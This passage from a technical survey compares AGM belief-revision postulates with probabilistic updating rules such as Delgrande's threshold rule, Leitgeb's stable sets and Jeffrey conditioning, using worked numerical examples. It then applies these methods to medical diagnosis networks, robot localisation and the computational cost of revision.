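Delgrande's *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence* avoids the paradox by selecting worlds instead of sentences. The reasoner takes worlds in descending order of probability, taking tied worlds together, until their total probability reaches the threshold. She believes whatever is true in every world she has taken, so if she believes two sentences, she also believes their conjunction. In the lottery, all 100 worlds tie, so she takes them all and believes only that some ticket will win. Everything she believes still reaches the threshold, but she no longer believes every sentence that reaches it.

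Delgrande assumes that new information comes from a sensor of known reliability q, between 0.5 and 1, and in effect applies Pearl's method with a likelihood ratio of q to 1 − q. Each single step is also a Jeffrey update, so any problem that arises in one step can also arise under Jeffrey's rule.

Closure, consistency and extensionality still hold, but the other five AGM postulates can fail. Success can fail because one report may not make a sentence probable enough to be believed. With a reliability of 0.8, a first report raises *r* from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second independent one raises it to 0.94, past the researcher's threshold of 0.92. Delgrande shows that enough repetitions always lead to acceptance if the sentence had a positive probability. This failure looks more like an improvement than a loss, since critics have often complained that AGM theory makes people believe the latest message.

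The failure of vacuity matters more. In Delgrande's counterexample the threshold is 0.9, and a report of *b* arrives with a reliability of 0.9.

| World | Before | After the report of b |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.46 | 0.802 |
| a and not-b | 0.46 | 0.089 |
| not-a and b | 0.06 | 0.105 |
| not-a and not-b | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| **Belief** | a | b |

The report is consistent with *a*, so vacuity requires the reasoner to keep *a* and add *b*. Instead she gives up *a*, because its probability has fallen from 0.92 to 0.891. More reports of *b* would not restore her belief in *a*. The probability of *a* given *b* is only 0.46/0.52, or 0.885, so "*a* and *b*" cannot reach 0.9 whatever probability she gives to *b*.

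This hardly seems a mistake on her part. Evidence can count against a belief without contradicting it, but AGM theory takes only contradiction into account. Lin's example of the three composers supported the same conclusion, but it relied on intuition about what a reasonable person might do. Here the probabilities show how much less probable the belief has become.

Inclusion can fail when a reasoner hears what she already believes. Suppose "*a* and *b*" has a probability of 0.96, "*a* and not-*b*" has 0.02, and the other two worlds have 0.01 each. It takes the first two worlds together to reach a threshold of 0.97, so she believes *a* and has no opinion about *b*. A report of *a* with a reliability of 0.8 raises the first world to 0.975. That world now meets the threshold by itself, so she comes to believe *b* as well. Delgrande finds this curious and proposes that any world that was open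 before and agrees with the report should stay open. This repair restores inclusion and superexpansion, but the reasoner then has to remember which worlds were open, because her probabilities no longer determine what she believes.

Of the four Darwiche–Pearl postulates, only DP3 always holds. Delgrande attributes the failures to the ordering that AGM theory uses, which treats all open worlds as equally plausible even though their probabilities usually differ. A later report can reveal the difference. If worlds are compared by probability alone, the corresponding conditions on the ordering all hold.

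### Withdrawing a belief by lowering its probability

The researcher contracts by a belief when she lowers its probability until she no longer holds it. This breaks the two identities that connect contraction with revision. After the first report, the four worlds have probabilities of 0.76, 0.19, 0.01 and 0.04, and at a threshold of 0.92 she believes *r*. If she then withdraws *r* by lowering its probability to 0.9, the worlds have probabilities of 0.72, 0.18, 0.02 and 0.08. The two *r*-worlds together no longer reach the threshold, so she readmits "not-*r* and not-*h*" as a possibility and believes only "if *h* then *r*".

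Under the Levi identity, she should revise by not-*r* by adding it to this result, and so believe "not-*r* and not-*h*". But if she lowers *r* directly to 0.05, that conjunction has a probability of only 0.76, so she believes not-*r* alone. The Harper identity also fails. Under it, she can keep only what follows from both *r* and not-*r*, which is just the logical truths, yet she has kept "if *h* then *r*". Both identities would have held if she had lowered *r* further, to 0.5, so the result depends on the size of the cut, which AGM theory does not represent.

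Recovery can also fail for plain beliefs. If the worlds have probabilities of 0.93, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01, she believes "*r* and *h*". When she lowers the probability of *r* from 0.98 to 0.91, the two *r*-worlds have 0.864 and 0.046 and the others have 0.045 each. She now needs all four worlds to reach 0.92, so she is left with no opinions. Adding *r* to this empty belief set gives back *r* but not *h*. If she instead uses Jeffrey's rule to raise *r* to 0.98 again, she regains her original probabilities and both beliefs, because the ratios within *r* have not changed.

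The postulates seem more at fault for these conflicts than the sharp cut-off for belief, although the cut-off does mean that a drop in probability from 0.921 to 0.919 can remove a belief. Under the Levi identity, the researcher would have to accept that the hypothesis is false while giving it a probability of 0.23. In general, the postulates relate one belief set to another, and belief sets omit the information that determines how strongly the evidence bears on each belief.

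### Stable sets

Hannes Leitgeb proposed a way to read beliefs off probabilities that fits AGM theory much better. He asks for probability that stays high when more information arrives. A set of worlds X is stable at a threshold t, where t is at least 0.5, if:

P(X | Y) > t, for every Y that overlaps X and has positive probability

Only information that contradicts X can then bring its probability down to t or below. To test a set X, it is enough to check each Y made up of a single world w from X and everything outside X, since these lower X's probability the most. For a threshold of 0.5, every world in X must be more probable than all the worlds outside X put together. At a higher threshold, each world in X must be more than t/(1 − t) times as probable as all the worlds outside X put together.

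Of any two stable sets, one contains the other, at least if every world has a positive probability. Otherwise each would contain a world that the other lacked, and each of those worlds would have to be more probable than the other, which is impossible. So there is a smallest stable set, and Leitgeb's reasoner believes whatever is true in every world in it. Conjunctions of beliefs are beliefs for the same reason as before. In the lottery, no ticket is more probable than another, so only the set of all worlds is stable.

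The Lockean rule accepts every sentence whose probability is at or above a threshold. *Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the accepted sentences contain all their own consequences exactly when they are the sentences true in every world of a set that is stable at 0.5. The probability of that set is a suitable threshold. After the report, the two *r*-worlds have probabilities 0.76 and 0.19. Each exceeds the 0.05 outside, so they form a stable set, and a Lockean threshold of 0.95 gives exactly the belief set Cn({r}). On this view, the lottery paradox shows only that no single threshold suits every probability function, not that thresholds never work.

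Much depends on the threshold for stability, as the instrument example shows.

| Threshold | Before the report | *r* at 0.95 | *r* at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | r if and only if h | r and h | not-r and not-h |
| 0.78 | none | r | not-r |
| 0.85 | none | none | none |

With a belief threshold of 0.5, the researcher boldly accepts "*r* and *h*", which has a probability of 0.76. With a threshold of 0.85, she gains no new beliefs. Only a narrow range of thresholds between these values gives the cautious results she wanted.

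Stability also depends on how finely the worlds divide the possibilities. Suppose each world also specifies how two fair coins landed in another room. "*r* and *h*" now splits into four worlds with a probability of 0.19 each, less than the combined 0.24 of the worlds outside them. The only larger set that passes the test is the set of all worlds. Adding two irrelevant coins to the model therefore removes all the researcher's beliefs about the instrument, even at the lowest threshold.

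### What Kelly and Lin's theorem rules out

Because stable sets are nested, they can serve as Grove's spheres. A reasoner who learns p finds the smallest stable set that contains a p-world and believes whatever is true in all the p-worlds in that set. This method satisfies all eight AGM postulates. She could instead condition her probabilities on p and find the smallest stable set of the resulting probability function, which can give her different beliefs.

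Mierzewski illustrates this with an urn in which either 30 per cent of the marbles are black (type A) or 70 per cent are (type B). The two types are equally likely. An agent draws ten marbles with replacement and gets four black ones. Conditioning raises her probability for type A to 0.845, so at a threshold of 0.5 she believes the urn is type A. Under AGM revision she stays undecided, because the smallest stable set of her prior contains both "type A with four black" and "type B with four black". Membership in the set does not reflect that the first outcome was more than five times as probable as the second.

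Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin proved that no sensible rule for reading beliefs off probabilities can remove such conflicts altogether. An acceptance rule assigns a belief set to each probability function. A method of revision tracks conditioning if reading off beliefs and then revising them gives the same result as conditioning and then reading off beliefs, for every probability function and every piece of evidence with positive probability. They showed that once there are more than two worlds, no AGM method tracks conditioning under any sensible acceptance rule. A sensible rule never accepts a contradiction and meets three further conditions on which probability functions may lead to which beliefs. Mierzewski notes that the proof needs only inclusion and vacuity, so dropping the other postulates would not help.

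The theorem shows that a reasoner who conditions and uses a sensible rule to derive beliefs from probabilities cannot always satisfy both inclusion and vacuity. It does not show that plain beliefs and probabilities are incompatible, or that AGM revision and conditioning never agree. Under Leitgeb's rule, a reasoner who conditions satisfies vacuity but can violate inclusion. In *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, Kelly and Lin (2012) prefer to combine an odds-based rule proposed by Isaac Levi with Yoav Shoham's method of revision, which satisfies inclusion but not vacuity.

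Under the odds-based rule, a reasoner excludes a world if some other world is more than a set number of times as probable. If that number is 10 and three worlds have probabilities of 0.8, 0.13 and 0.07, she excludes the third because the first is more than eleven times as probable. If she then learns that the first world is not the actual one, vacuity requires her to believe that the second is. But she excluded the third only by comparison with the first, and the second is less than twice as probable as the third. Under the rule, she therefore no longer excludes the third, which seems right, since conditioning gives the second a probability of only 0.65.

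Mierzewski found that raising the stability threshold after each update does not generally restore agreement. But if a reasoner forgets her exact probabilities, keeps only an ordering of worlds, and then adopts the probability function of greatest entropy that fits the ordering, conditioning and Leitgeb's rule together produce AGM revision. This suggests that AGM revision suits people who have lost their exact probabilities or never had them.

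### Which principles survive

*Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2023) develops a rule like Delgrande's but applies it to the answers to a question instead of to worlds. A person takes answers in order, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches the threshold, and she conditions on what she discovers. The table compares this rule with the plain Lockean rule and the odds-based rule by how each lets her beliefs change when she discovers p. AGM theory implies all five principles in the table.

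| Principle | Lockean rule | Goodman and Salow | Odds-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| If p is consistent with her beliefs, she gives up none of them | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| If p is consistent with her beliefs, she reverses none of them | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| If she already believes p, she forms no new beliefs | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| If she already believes p, she gives up no beliefs | Fails | Holds | Holds |
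| If she already believes p, she reverses no beliefs | Holds above about 0.62 | Holds | Holds |

Reversing a belief means going from believing something to believing its negation. The figure in the bottom row is a threshold whose exact value is (√5 − 1)/2.

Goodman and Salow defend the failures with the example of a fair coin that someone will flip until it lands heads. At a threshold of 0.99, you believe that heads will come within seven flips, which has a probability of 127/128. If the first flip lands tails, which is consistent with your beliefs, you then believe only that heads will come by the eighth flip, so you have given up a belief. This is surely correct, since tails on the first flip does not make heads more likely on later flips. If someone instead tells you that heads did come within seven flips, you already believed that, but you now have good reason to believe that it came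 within six.

Reversals are rarer. Suppose you hold a deck that is 90 per cent likely to be fair and otherwise consists of 52 aces of spades. At a threshold of 0.85, you believe that it is fair. You then draw an ace of spades, which a fair deck could also produce. The probability of the trick deck rises to about 0.852, so you now believe it is the trick deck. This reversal depends on the question being only whether the deck is fair. Goodman and Salow's rule and the odds-based rule both forbid such reversals if every discovery changes the relative probability of two answers only by ruling one of them out.

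Trying to secure that condition by always asking the most detailed question can leave a person with no beliefs at all. Before 100 flips of a fair coin, you presumably believe that it will not land heads more than 90 times. But if the question is which exact sequence will occur, all the answers are equally probable, so you can't rule out any of them, including those with more than 90 heads.

Goodman and Salow's examples also count against the rival theories. When someone flips a coin until it lands heads, each outcome is as probable as all later outcomes together. Only the full set of outcomes is therefore stable, and Leitgeb's reasoner cannot believe that heads will come within a thousand flips. The odds-based rule instead permits too much belief. If the question includes which card you will draw, the trick deck has a probability of 0.1 and each card from the fair deck about 0.017. With a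 limit of five to one, you would believe that you hold the trick deck, although you think it 90 per cent likely that you do not. Goodman and Salow's rule avoids both results, but it makes every belief relative to a question.

### Choosing a weight that fits AGM revision

Kelly and Lin's theorem concerns evidence that receives probability 1. Under Jeffrey's rule the reasoner also chooses a weight for the evidence, and she might choose one that makes her new beliefs agree with AGM revision. In *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting* (2025), Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues determine when such a weight exists. They give every world a positive probability and set the threshold for stability at 0.5.

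The reasoner extracts an ordering of worlds from the probabilities. The smallest stable set forms the top level. The reasoner removes that set, makes the smallest stable set among the remaining worlds the next level, and repeats until no worlds are left. Revising by this ordering in the usual way satisfies all eight AGM postulates. Every AGM revision also arises from some probability function in this way.

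That fixes her new beliefs, but not the probabilities behind them. Let M be the set of most plausible p-worlds. She raises p to a new probability s by Jeffrey's rule, and she wants M to be the smallest stable set afterwards. For M to be stable, each world w in M must outweigh everything outside M:

s × P(w)/P(p) > 1 − s × P(M)/P(p)

Rearranging this gives a lower bound, in which w is the least probable world in M:

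s > P(p) / (P(w) + P(M))

Every world in M was already more probable than all the p-worlds outside M together, so the bound is always below 1, and some weight short of certainty is always enough for acceptance.

M must also contain no smaller stable set. By the same calculation, a part X of M becomes stable as soon as s exceeds P(p)/(P(x) + P(X)), where x is the least probable world in X. So for every non-empty X smaller than M:

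s ≤ P(p) / (P(x) + P(X))

Delgrande and colleagues illustrate the bounds with four worlds, with p true in all but the third. The smallest stable set consists of the first three worlds, so M contains the first and second. P(p) is 0.75, and the lower bound is 0.75/(0.25 + 0.65), or about 0.833. The first world alone gives the upper bound, 0.75/(0.4 + 0.4), or 0.9375.

| World | Before | s = 0.82 | s = 0.85 | s = 0.92 | s = 0.95 |
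|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (p) | 0.40 | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.491 | 0.507 |
| 2 (p) | 0.25 | 0.273 | 0.283 | 0.307 | 0.317 |
| 3 (not-p) | 0.25 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.080 | 0.050 |
| 4 (p) | 0.10 | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| **Worlds still open** | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 |

At 0.82 she does not accept p. At 0.85 and 0.92 she believes what AGM revision requires. At 0.95 the first world's probability passes one half and exceeds that of all the others combined, so she also rules out the second world, although learning p gave her no reason to prefer the first to the second.

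Sometimes no weight works. Let p be true in two worlds with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and false in a third with probability 0.25. No smaller set of worlds is stable, so all three are open, and M contains the first two. The lower bound is 0.75/(0.25 + 0.75) and the upper bound is 0.75/(0.5 + 0.5), so *s* would have to be both greater than 0.75 and at most 0.75. As soon as the probability of p rises above 0.75, the probability of the first world exceeds 0.5, and the reasoner goes directly from suspending judgment on p to believing that the first world is actual.

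In the instrument example, the method lets the researcher backtrack without limit. Starting from her prior, if she accepts *r* at any weight above 0.625, she believes "*r* and *h*". If she accepted *r* at 0.95, the lower bound for then accepting not-*r* is again 0.625, and she comes to believe "not-*r* and not-*h*". Neither case has an upper bound below 1, because M contains a single world. Delgrande and colleagues recommend the smallest adequate weight because it makes the least change, but here that means acting on "*r* and *h*" when its probability is barely above 0.5.

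### The postulates that remain

Any weight above the lower bound satisfies success, vacuity and subexpansion, along with closure and extensionality. Inclusion and superexpansion are guaranteed only if the weight is also within the upper bound. Contradictory input is an exception, because Delgrande and colleagues, like Hansson, have the reasoner ignore it. They accept the possible loss of inclusion and superexpansion because, as p gains probability, some of the most plausible p-worlds may stop being serious candidates. They think the idea of minimal change behind these two postulates may be too strict for probabilities. Unlike this approach, Delgrande's earlier rule also violated vacuity.

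The Darwiche–Pearl postulates hold only in a weaker form. Jeffrey's rule never changes which of two p-worlds is more probable, but it can change the levels they belong to. Delgrande and colleagues describe a group of very improbable worlds with relative probabilities of 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, where p is false only in the second. At first the top three share a level. After the reasoner raises p to 0.9, the figures are 0.54, 0.10, 0.24 and 0.12, and the first world is more probable than the other three combined. It now ranks above the third, although p is true in both and they used to tie. In the weaker form, if one p-world ranks above another, the update can make them tie but can't reverse their order, and the same holds for two not-p worlds. A p-world that ranks above a not-p world never drops below it.

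Delgrande and colleagues suggest that this may be an advantage, since critics find DP2 too strong. But relaxing DP2 does not by itself solve the party example, because Jeffrey's rule preserves the old ratios among the rejected worlds, so the belief about Bob is still lost.

### When no weight is available

Flaminio and colleagues point out that this method gives no answer when the two bounds conflict. They show that the values of *s* between the lower bound and 1 divide into finitely many intervals, each with its own smallest stable set. For example, suppose five worlds have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, and p is true in the first, second and fifth. Values of *s* above 0.75 and up to 0.9375 leave the first two worlds open, and higher values leave only the first. They propose using the midpoint of the lowest interval, so when the bounds conflict, the reasoner accepts the stronger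 belief that this interval yields. This always gives an answer, but inclusion and superexpansion can fail.

They also change what happens when the reasoner already believes p. Suppose four worlds have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and p is true in the first three. She believes p at 0.9, and the bounds allow any weight above 9/11 (about 0.818) up to 0.9. If she chose 0.85, hearing p would make her less confident of it. Flaminio and colleagues' rule prevents this absurd result by leaving her probabilities unchanged. But a second, independent witness to p then adds nothing, whereas under Delgrande's earlier rule each new report made the belief harder to overturn.

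Both methods start from the belief the reasoner is to end up with and work back to a weight. The bounds do not depend on the assistant's reliability. In the four-world example, accepting p requires a probability above 0.833. If the assistant's record supports only 0.8, the researcher must either overstate the evidence or decline to accept the report. If the record supports 0.95, the researcher can use that probability only by also adopting a belief that AGM theory forbids.

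## Applying the methods to practical reasoning problems

The instrument example has only two propositions, and the researcher has a prior that covers both. Doctors and robots rarely have such a simple problem or such a complete prior. Their choice of method depends mainly on four questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user have probabilities for the relevant propositions? | Conditioning or Jeffrey's rule | Sets of probability functions if she has some figures, otherwise ranks or an AGM ordering |
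| Might a source withdraw its evidence? | Jeffrey's rule with weights short of 1, conditioning on the report, or a list of evidence kept apart from the prior | Ordinary conditioning |
| Will there be many revisions? | Ranks, or a stored prior with a list of evidence | A single AGM revision is enough |
| Does the model include every possibility that matters? | Any of these methods | None of them by itself |

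The user should also ask whether the news corrects a mistake or reports a change. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, trace this distinction to a 1985 proposal by Keller and Winslett Wilkins. Revision suits new information about an unchanged world, and a different operation, update, suits news that the world has changed. The paper's results support the common view that conditioning is the probabilistic version of revision and that David Lewis's rule of imaging is the probabilistic version of update. Imaging moves the probability of each world where the new sentence is false to the most similar world where it is true.

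Suppose the researcher is certain of *r*, with probability 0.8 on "*r* and *h*" and 0.2 on "*r* and not-*h*". Someone then turns the instrument down, so the reading is no longer high, but this doesn't change whether *h* is true. Imaging moves the 0.8 to "not-*r* and *h*" and the 0.2 to "not-*r* and not-*h*", so *h* stays at 0.8. If the report had been wrong all along, the right probability for *h* would have been 0.2. Imaging can therefore raise a probability from 0 without any record of the prior, but it gives the wrong answer when the report was mistaken.

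### Uncertain evidence in a diagnostic network

*Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* uses 10,000 artificial records of visits to a general practitioner. Each record has a table of facts, such as whether the patient smokes or has pneumonia, and a written note about the symptoms. The task is to work out which symptoms the patient had. A Bayesian network of 14 variables represents the medical background, and a neural network reads the note.

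In the paper's worked example, the rest of the record gives a variable a probability of 0.3, and the neural network gives it 0.8. Let the variable be breathlessness. The program does not record breathlessness as a fact. Using Pearl's method, it enters a report that is 0.8 likely if the patient was breathless and 0.2 likely otherwise:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

This step keeps the probability that the patient is not breathless above 0. If the program had treated the neural network's output as certain, the two likelihoods would have been 1 and 0, and that probability would have fallen to 0. Because it did not, a nurse who finds that the note belongs to someone else can divide the odds by 4 and recover the earlier probability of 0.3.

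Entering the neural network's predictions into the Bayesian network can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the Bayesian network's own probabilities. The paper measures average precision, which is 1 if the program ranks every patient with a symptom above every patient without it. For pain, with 8,000 training records, the neural network alone scored 0.861, and entering its predictions into the Bayesian network raised the score to 0.883. With only 100 training records, the same step lowered the score from 0.618 to 0.567, because the Bayesian network had learned its probabilities from too little data.

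*MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that questions patients. A language model turns each answer into a finding with one of five levels of confidence, and a separate program calculates the probabilities of the diseases. If a patient says "I think I had a fever", the program mixes the usual likelihood of a fever under each disease with a neutral value, giving the usual likelihood a weight equal to the confidence. Suppose the confidence is 0.6, the neutral value is 0.5, and one disease never causes fever while another causes it in 90 per cent of cases. The likelihoods are then 0.2 and 0.74 instead of 0 and 0.9. The answer favours the second disease by 3.7 to 1 but does not rule out the first.

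If the patient sounds fully confident, the program conditions in the ordinary way, and a likelihood of 0 would eliminate the disease. For one of its databases, the system also guards against this by estimating likelihoods from about a million artificial records with a standard method that in effect adds a little to every count. Even a symptom that no recorded patient had therefore gets a positive probability. In tests with simulated patients, the system made better diagnoses than leading language models working alone, but this result is for the whole system and does not isolate the effect of treating hedged answers as uncertain.

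### A robot that has lost its place

Monte Carlo localisation lets a robot with a map of a building work out where it is. A program represents the robot's beliefs with a fixed number of particles, each a guess about the robot's position and direction. The share of particles in a region represents the probability that the robot is there. At each step, the program moves the particles according to the robot's measured motion and weights each one by how well it predicts the latest sensor reading. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights.

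A region with no particles has, in effect, probability 0. This matters if someone picks the robot up and puts it down elsewhere, which roboticists call the kidnapped robot problem. Suppose there are ten rooms, all 1,000 particles are in room 1, and the robot is now in room 7. The robot then gets a sensor reading that is 90 times as likely in room 7 as in any other room. Every particle fits the reading badly, but the program rescales the weights to add up to 1, so room 1 keeps all the probability.

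Now suppose the program first replaces 100 particles with new ones spread evenly over the ten rooms. Room 7 gets 10, so after the reading it has 10 × 90 = 900 of the 1,890 units of weight, or 48 per cent. A second reading of the same kind raises this to 99 per cent. Injecting the new particles is the step that raises room 7's probability above zero. Like Gärdenfors's revision, this step requires information that the present state does not contain. Here that information comes from the map.

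Thrun, Fox and colleagues (2000), in *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*, tested this in 1,000 simulated runs in which they moved the robot at step 100. The plain filter never recovered, but a filter with added random particles did. A third version, which recovered fastest, proposed some positions that fitted the latest reading and weighted them by how well they agreed with the robot's earlier belief and its movements. They also used recordings from Minerva, a robot that guided visitors around a Smithsonian museum. In one recording of about 4,000 seconds, an error in the measured motion made the plain filter lose track of the robot's position after about 630 seconds. It never recovered, but both of the other versions did.

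The program can also avoid the zero by assuming that the sensors are noisier than they are. Particles that fit a reading badly then keep more weight, so more of them survive. This corresponds to raising *r* to 0.95 instead of 1. In a simulation with very accurate sensors, assuming extra noise reduced the error, but Thrun and colleagues object that it throws away information.

They also object that random injection stops the particles from approximating the correct probabilities, however many particles there are. But those probabilities are correct only if nobody moves the robot. A model that gave the robot a small chance of being moved anywhere at each step would put some particles in every region as part of its normal operation.

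The program also needs a rule for when to inject particles. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests injecting them at every step. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar (2026), in *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments*, do so only when a drone seems lost. Before rescaling the weights, their program records how well the particles predict each reading. If the recent average of this measure falls below its long-run average, the program replaces up to 30 per cent of the particles. In a simulated kidnapping, the drone found its position after 2.9 seconds, compared with 16.9 seconds using the plain filter. The plain filter also recovered, so this test shows that injection speeds up recovery but does not show that recovery requires it.

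False alarms can make injection harmful. When obstacles moved around a simulated ten-metre arena, they produced readings that the map could not explain, and the program scattered particles needlessly. On one route, this raised the average error from 0.12 to 0.73 metres. The final version first discards readings that conflict with what the map predicts from the drone's last estimated position, which cut the error to 0.05 metres. But a badly lost drone may discard all its readings and so get no sign that it is lost. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar acknowledge that this could delay recovery, though they rarely saw it happen. Makinson's screened revision carries a similar risk, since a reasoner who rejects everything that contradicts her core beliefs cannot discover that one of them is false. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar also flew a real drone, with average errors of 0.06 to 0.08 metres, but tested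 the kidnapping only in simulation.

### The cost of revising many propositions

These applications from 2025 and 2026 all use probabilities. The recent work on AGM revision described in earlier sections consists of theorems and small examples. One obstacle to using it on larger problems is the amount of computation required, since even twenty yes-or-no propositions give 1,048,576 worlds.

An AGM reasoner can avoid listing the worlds by storing the messages in order and working out her beliefs when she needs them. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) shows that deciding whether she believes a given sentence after a series of revisions is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, even if every revision is lexicographic. This means that a computer may have to solve many satisfiability problems, each time checking whether any world makes a given formula true. The number of these problems grows only moderately with the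 length of the series, but no known program solves all of them quickly.

*Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) reports the same result for natural revision, but finds that the two methods differ on a simpler task, deciding which of two worlds is more plausible. This is easy for lexicographic revision. If all worlds start out equally plausible, the computer looks for the latest message that is true in only one of the two worlds, and that world is more plausible. Under natural revision, the answer also depends on which worlds were most plausible at each earlier step, and the task is at least as hard as satisfiability.

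The postulates do not limit how much computation revision can require. *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (2022) proves that iterated revision is Turing complete, even when the revision method must satisfy the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. This means that a suitable method can carry out any computation that a computer can.

A Jeffrey update on a full list of worlds takes one multiplication per world. A Bayesian network avoids the list by recording only how each variable depends on a few others. Kesmen and colleagues' largest database has 49 diseases and 314 features, which would give more than 10⁹⁴ combinations of answers even if each feature had only two values. Their program needs probabilities for only about 15,000 disease-feature pairs, because it assumes that a patient's answers are independent given the disease.

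Even so, to apply Jeffrey's rule in a network, the program must calculate the old probability of *r*. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) cites proofs that calculating probabilities in networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability, and that even crude approximations can be intractable. These are worst-case results, and simplifying a particular network can make the calculation much easier.

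Once the program has the old probability, it can convert a single target into a likelihood ratio. *Emergency Response Inference Mapping (ERIMap)* (2024) does this with observations made during emergencies. Several targets are harder to handle because meeting one can disturb another. Langevin and Valtorta compare three algorithms that search, among the probability functions that meet all the targets, for the one closest to the old function by cross-entropy. The problem arises when programs send each other their probabilities. Valtorta, Kim and Vomlel studied that case in *Soft Evidential Update for Probabilistic Multiagent Systems* (2001).

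### Revising statements about probabilities

Users often know some probabilities but not others. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, credit George Boole with observing that incomplete information may determine only a range for a probability. If a user knows only that *r* has probability 0.95 and *h* has probability 0.5, "*r* and *h*" can have any probability from 0.45 to 0.5. *Probabilistic Deduction with Conditional Constraints over Basic Events* (2011) proves that finding the narrowest range from many statements is NP-hard, even when the statements are simple.

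Zhuang, Delgrande and colleagues (2017), in *A Unifying Framework for Probabilistic Belief Revision*, apply AGM revision directly to statements about probability. A statement can give the probability of one sentence or compare the probabilities of two by their ratio or difference, and the figure can be exact, a minimum or a maximum. The reasoner's beliefs are a set of these statements together with all their consequences. She revises the set by the partial meet method, using a selection function to decide which statements to give up. Zhuang and colleagues prove that the revision operations defined this way are exactly those that satisfy the six basic AGM postulates.

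Suppose the researcher believes only that *r* has probability 0.5 and that *h* has probability at least 0.3. If she learns that *r* has probability 0.95, she can replace the first belief and keep the second, without specifying how the reading and the hypothesis are related. The new information can also be a range. Zhuang and colleagues mention that an average American has a 1 per cent chance of developing Type 1 diabetes by age 70, but someone with an affected close relative has a 10 to 20 per cent chance.

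Jeffrey conditioning and imaging are special cases of the method. If the researcher starts with a complete probability function and the selection preserves all the probability ratios within *r* and within not-*r*, the result is a Jeffrey update. Other selections produce imaging.

The method also lets the researcher raise a sentence's probability from 0, but it does not determine the result. After she conditions on *r*, both not-*r* worlds have probability 0. Her beliefs then include the statement that "not-*r* and not-*h*" is four times as probable as "not-*r* and *h*", and also the statement that the two are equally probable, since both probabilities are 0. If she learns that not-*r* has probability 1, she can keep only one of these statements. The first gives *h* a probability of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.5, and the postulates allow either. The selection function therefore has to supply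 the ratio that was in her prior.

### Hypotheses that nobody has formulated

The drone's program could inject particles anywhere because its map covered every position. If the map had left out a room, no particle could have landed there. A doctor faces the same problem when a patient has a disease she has never heard of.

Suppose she considers only diseases A and B, with a probability of 0.5 each. The patient's symptoms have a probability of 0.02 under A and 0.001 under B. Conditioning raises the probability of A to 0.95, although neither disease made the symptoms likely. Abstaining when no disease reaches a threshold, as Kesmen and colleagues' system does, would not help here. The drone's method gives a better warning because it compares how well all the hypotheses together predict this evidence with how well they usually predict evidence. It can show that a hypothesis may be missing, but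 it can't identify the missing hypothesis.

When someone describes a new disease, C, the doctor has to fit it into her probabilities. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for growing awareness called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same ratios. If the doctor applies it to her prior and gives C a probability of 0.01, A and B get 0.495 each. Suppose C makes the symptoms 90 per cent likely. Conditioning on the symptoms again gives A a probability of 0.51, B 0.03 and C 0.46. If she had kept only her current probabilities and set aside 0.01 for C, C would have stayed at 0.01. She therefore needs a record of her prior and the evidence, as she does when a report is withdrawn.

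The rule does not determine how much probability she should give C. Keeping the ratios can also be wrong. If doctors have been mistaking C for A, she should take C's probability from A's alone.

### Supposing and learning

Conditioning requires a person's probability for *h* after learning *r* to equal her earlier probability for *h* on the supposition that *r* is true. Bonanno, in *Supposing versus learning*, cites experimental evidence that people do not always meet this requirement. In 2012 Zhao, Crupi and colleagues found that people changed their probability for one event less when they supposed that another had occurred than when they learned that it had. A diagnostic network built by asking experts to suppose that a patient has a disease may therefore contain probabilities that differ from the experts' opinions about real cases.

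The finding does not show that people reason badly, because someone who learns *r* usually also learns how the news reached her, which can itself be evidence, as in the three prisoners problem. The finding also concerns news that was consistent with what people already believed, so it does not show how they recover from being certain of something false.

Bonanno illustrates the harder case with an example in which your friend Bob complains mostly about his long commute and sometimes about his small house. Bob views three houses and makes an offer on one. You believe that he chose house A, the closest to his work. If you merely suppose that he did not, you can go on believing that distance matters most to him and conclude that he chose B, the next closest. But if you learn that he did not choose A, you need an explanation. You may decide that size mattered more to him than you thought and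 that he chose C.

AGM revision gives only one result for each belief set and new sentence, so a single ordering cannot produce both answers. Bonanno argues that the theory can be read as an account of supposition instead of learning, a view that Levi also held. On this reading, the success postulate, which critics consider too demanding, becomes trivial because it requires only that *p* be true on the supposition that *p* is true. The difference affects how a user should construct the ordering. If she asks an expert what he would believe if not-*r* were true, she should specify whether he is to suppose not-*r* for the sake of argument or imagine that someone has just told him so.
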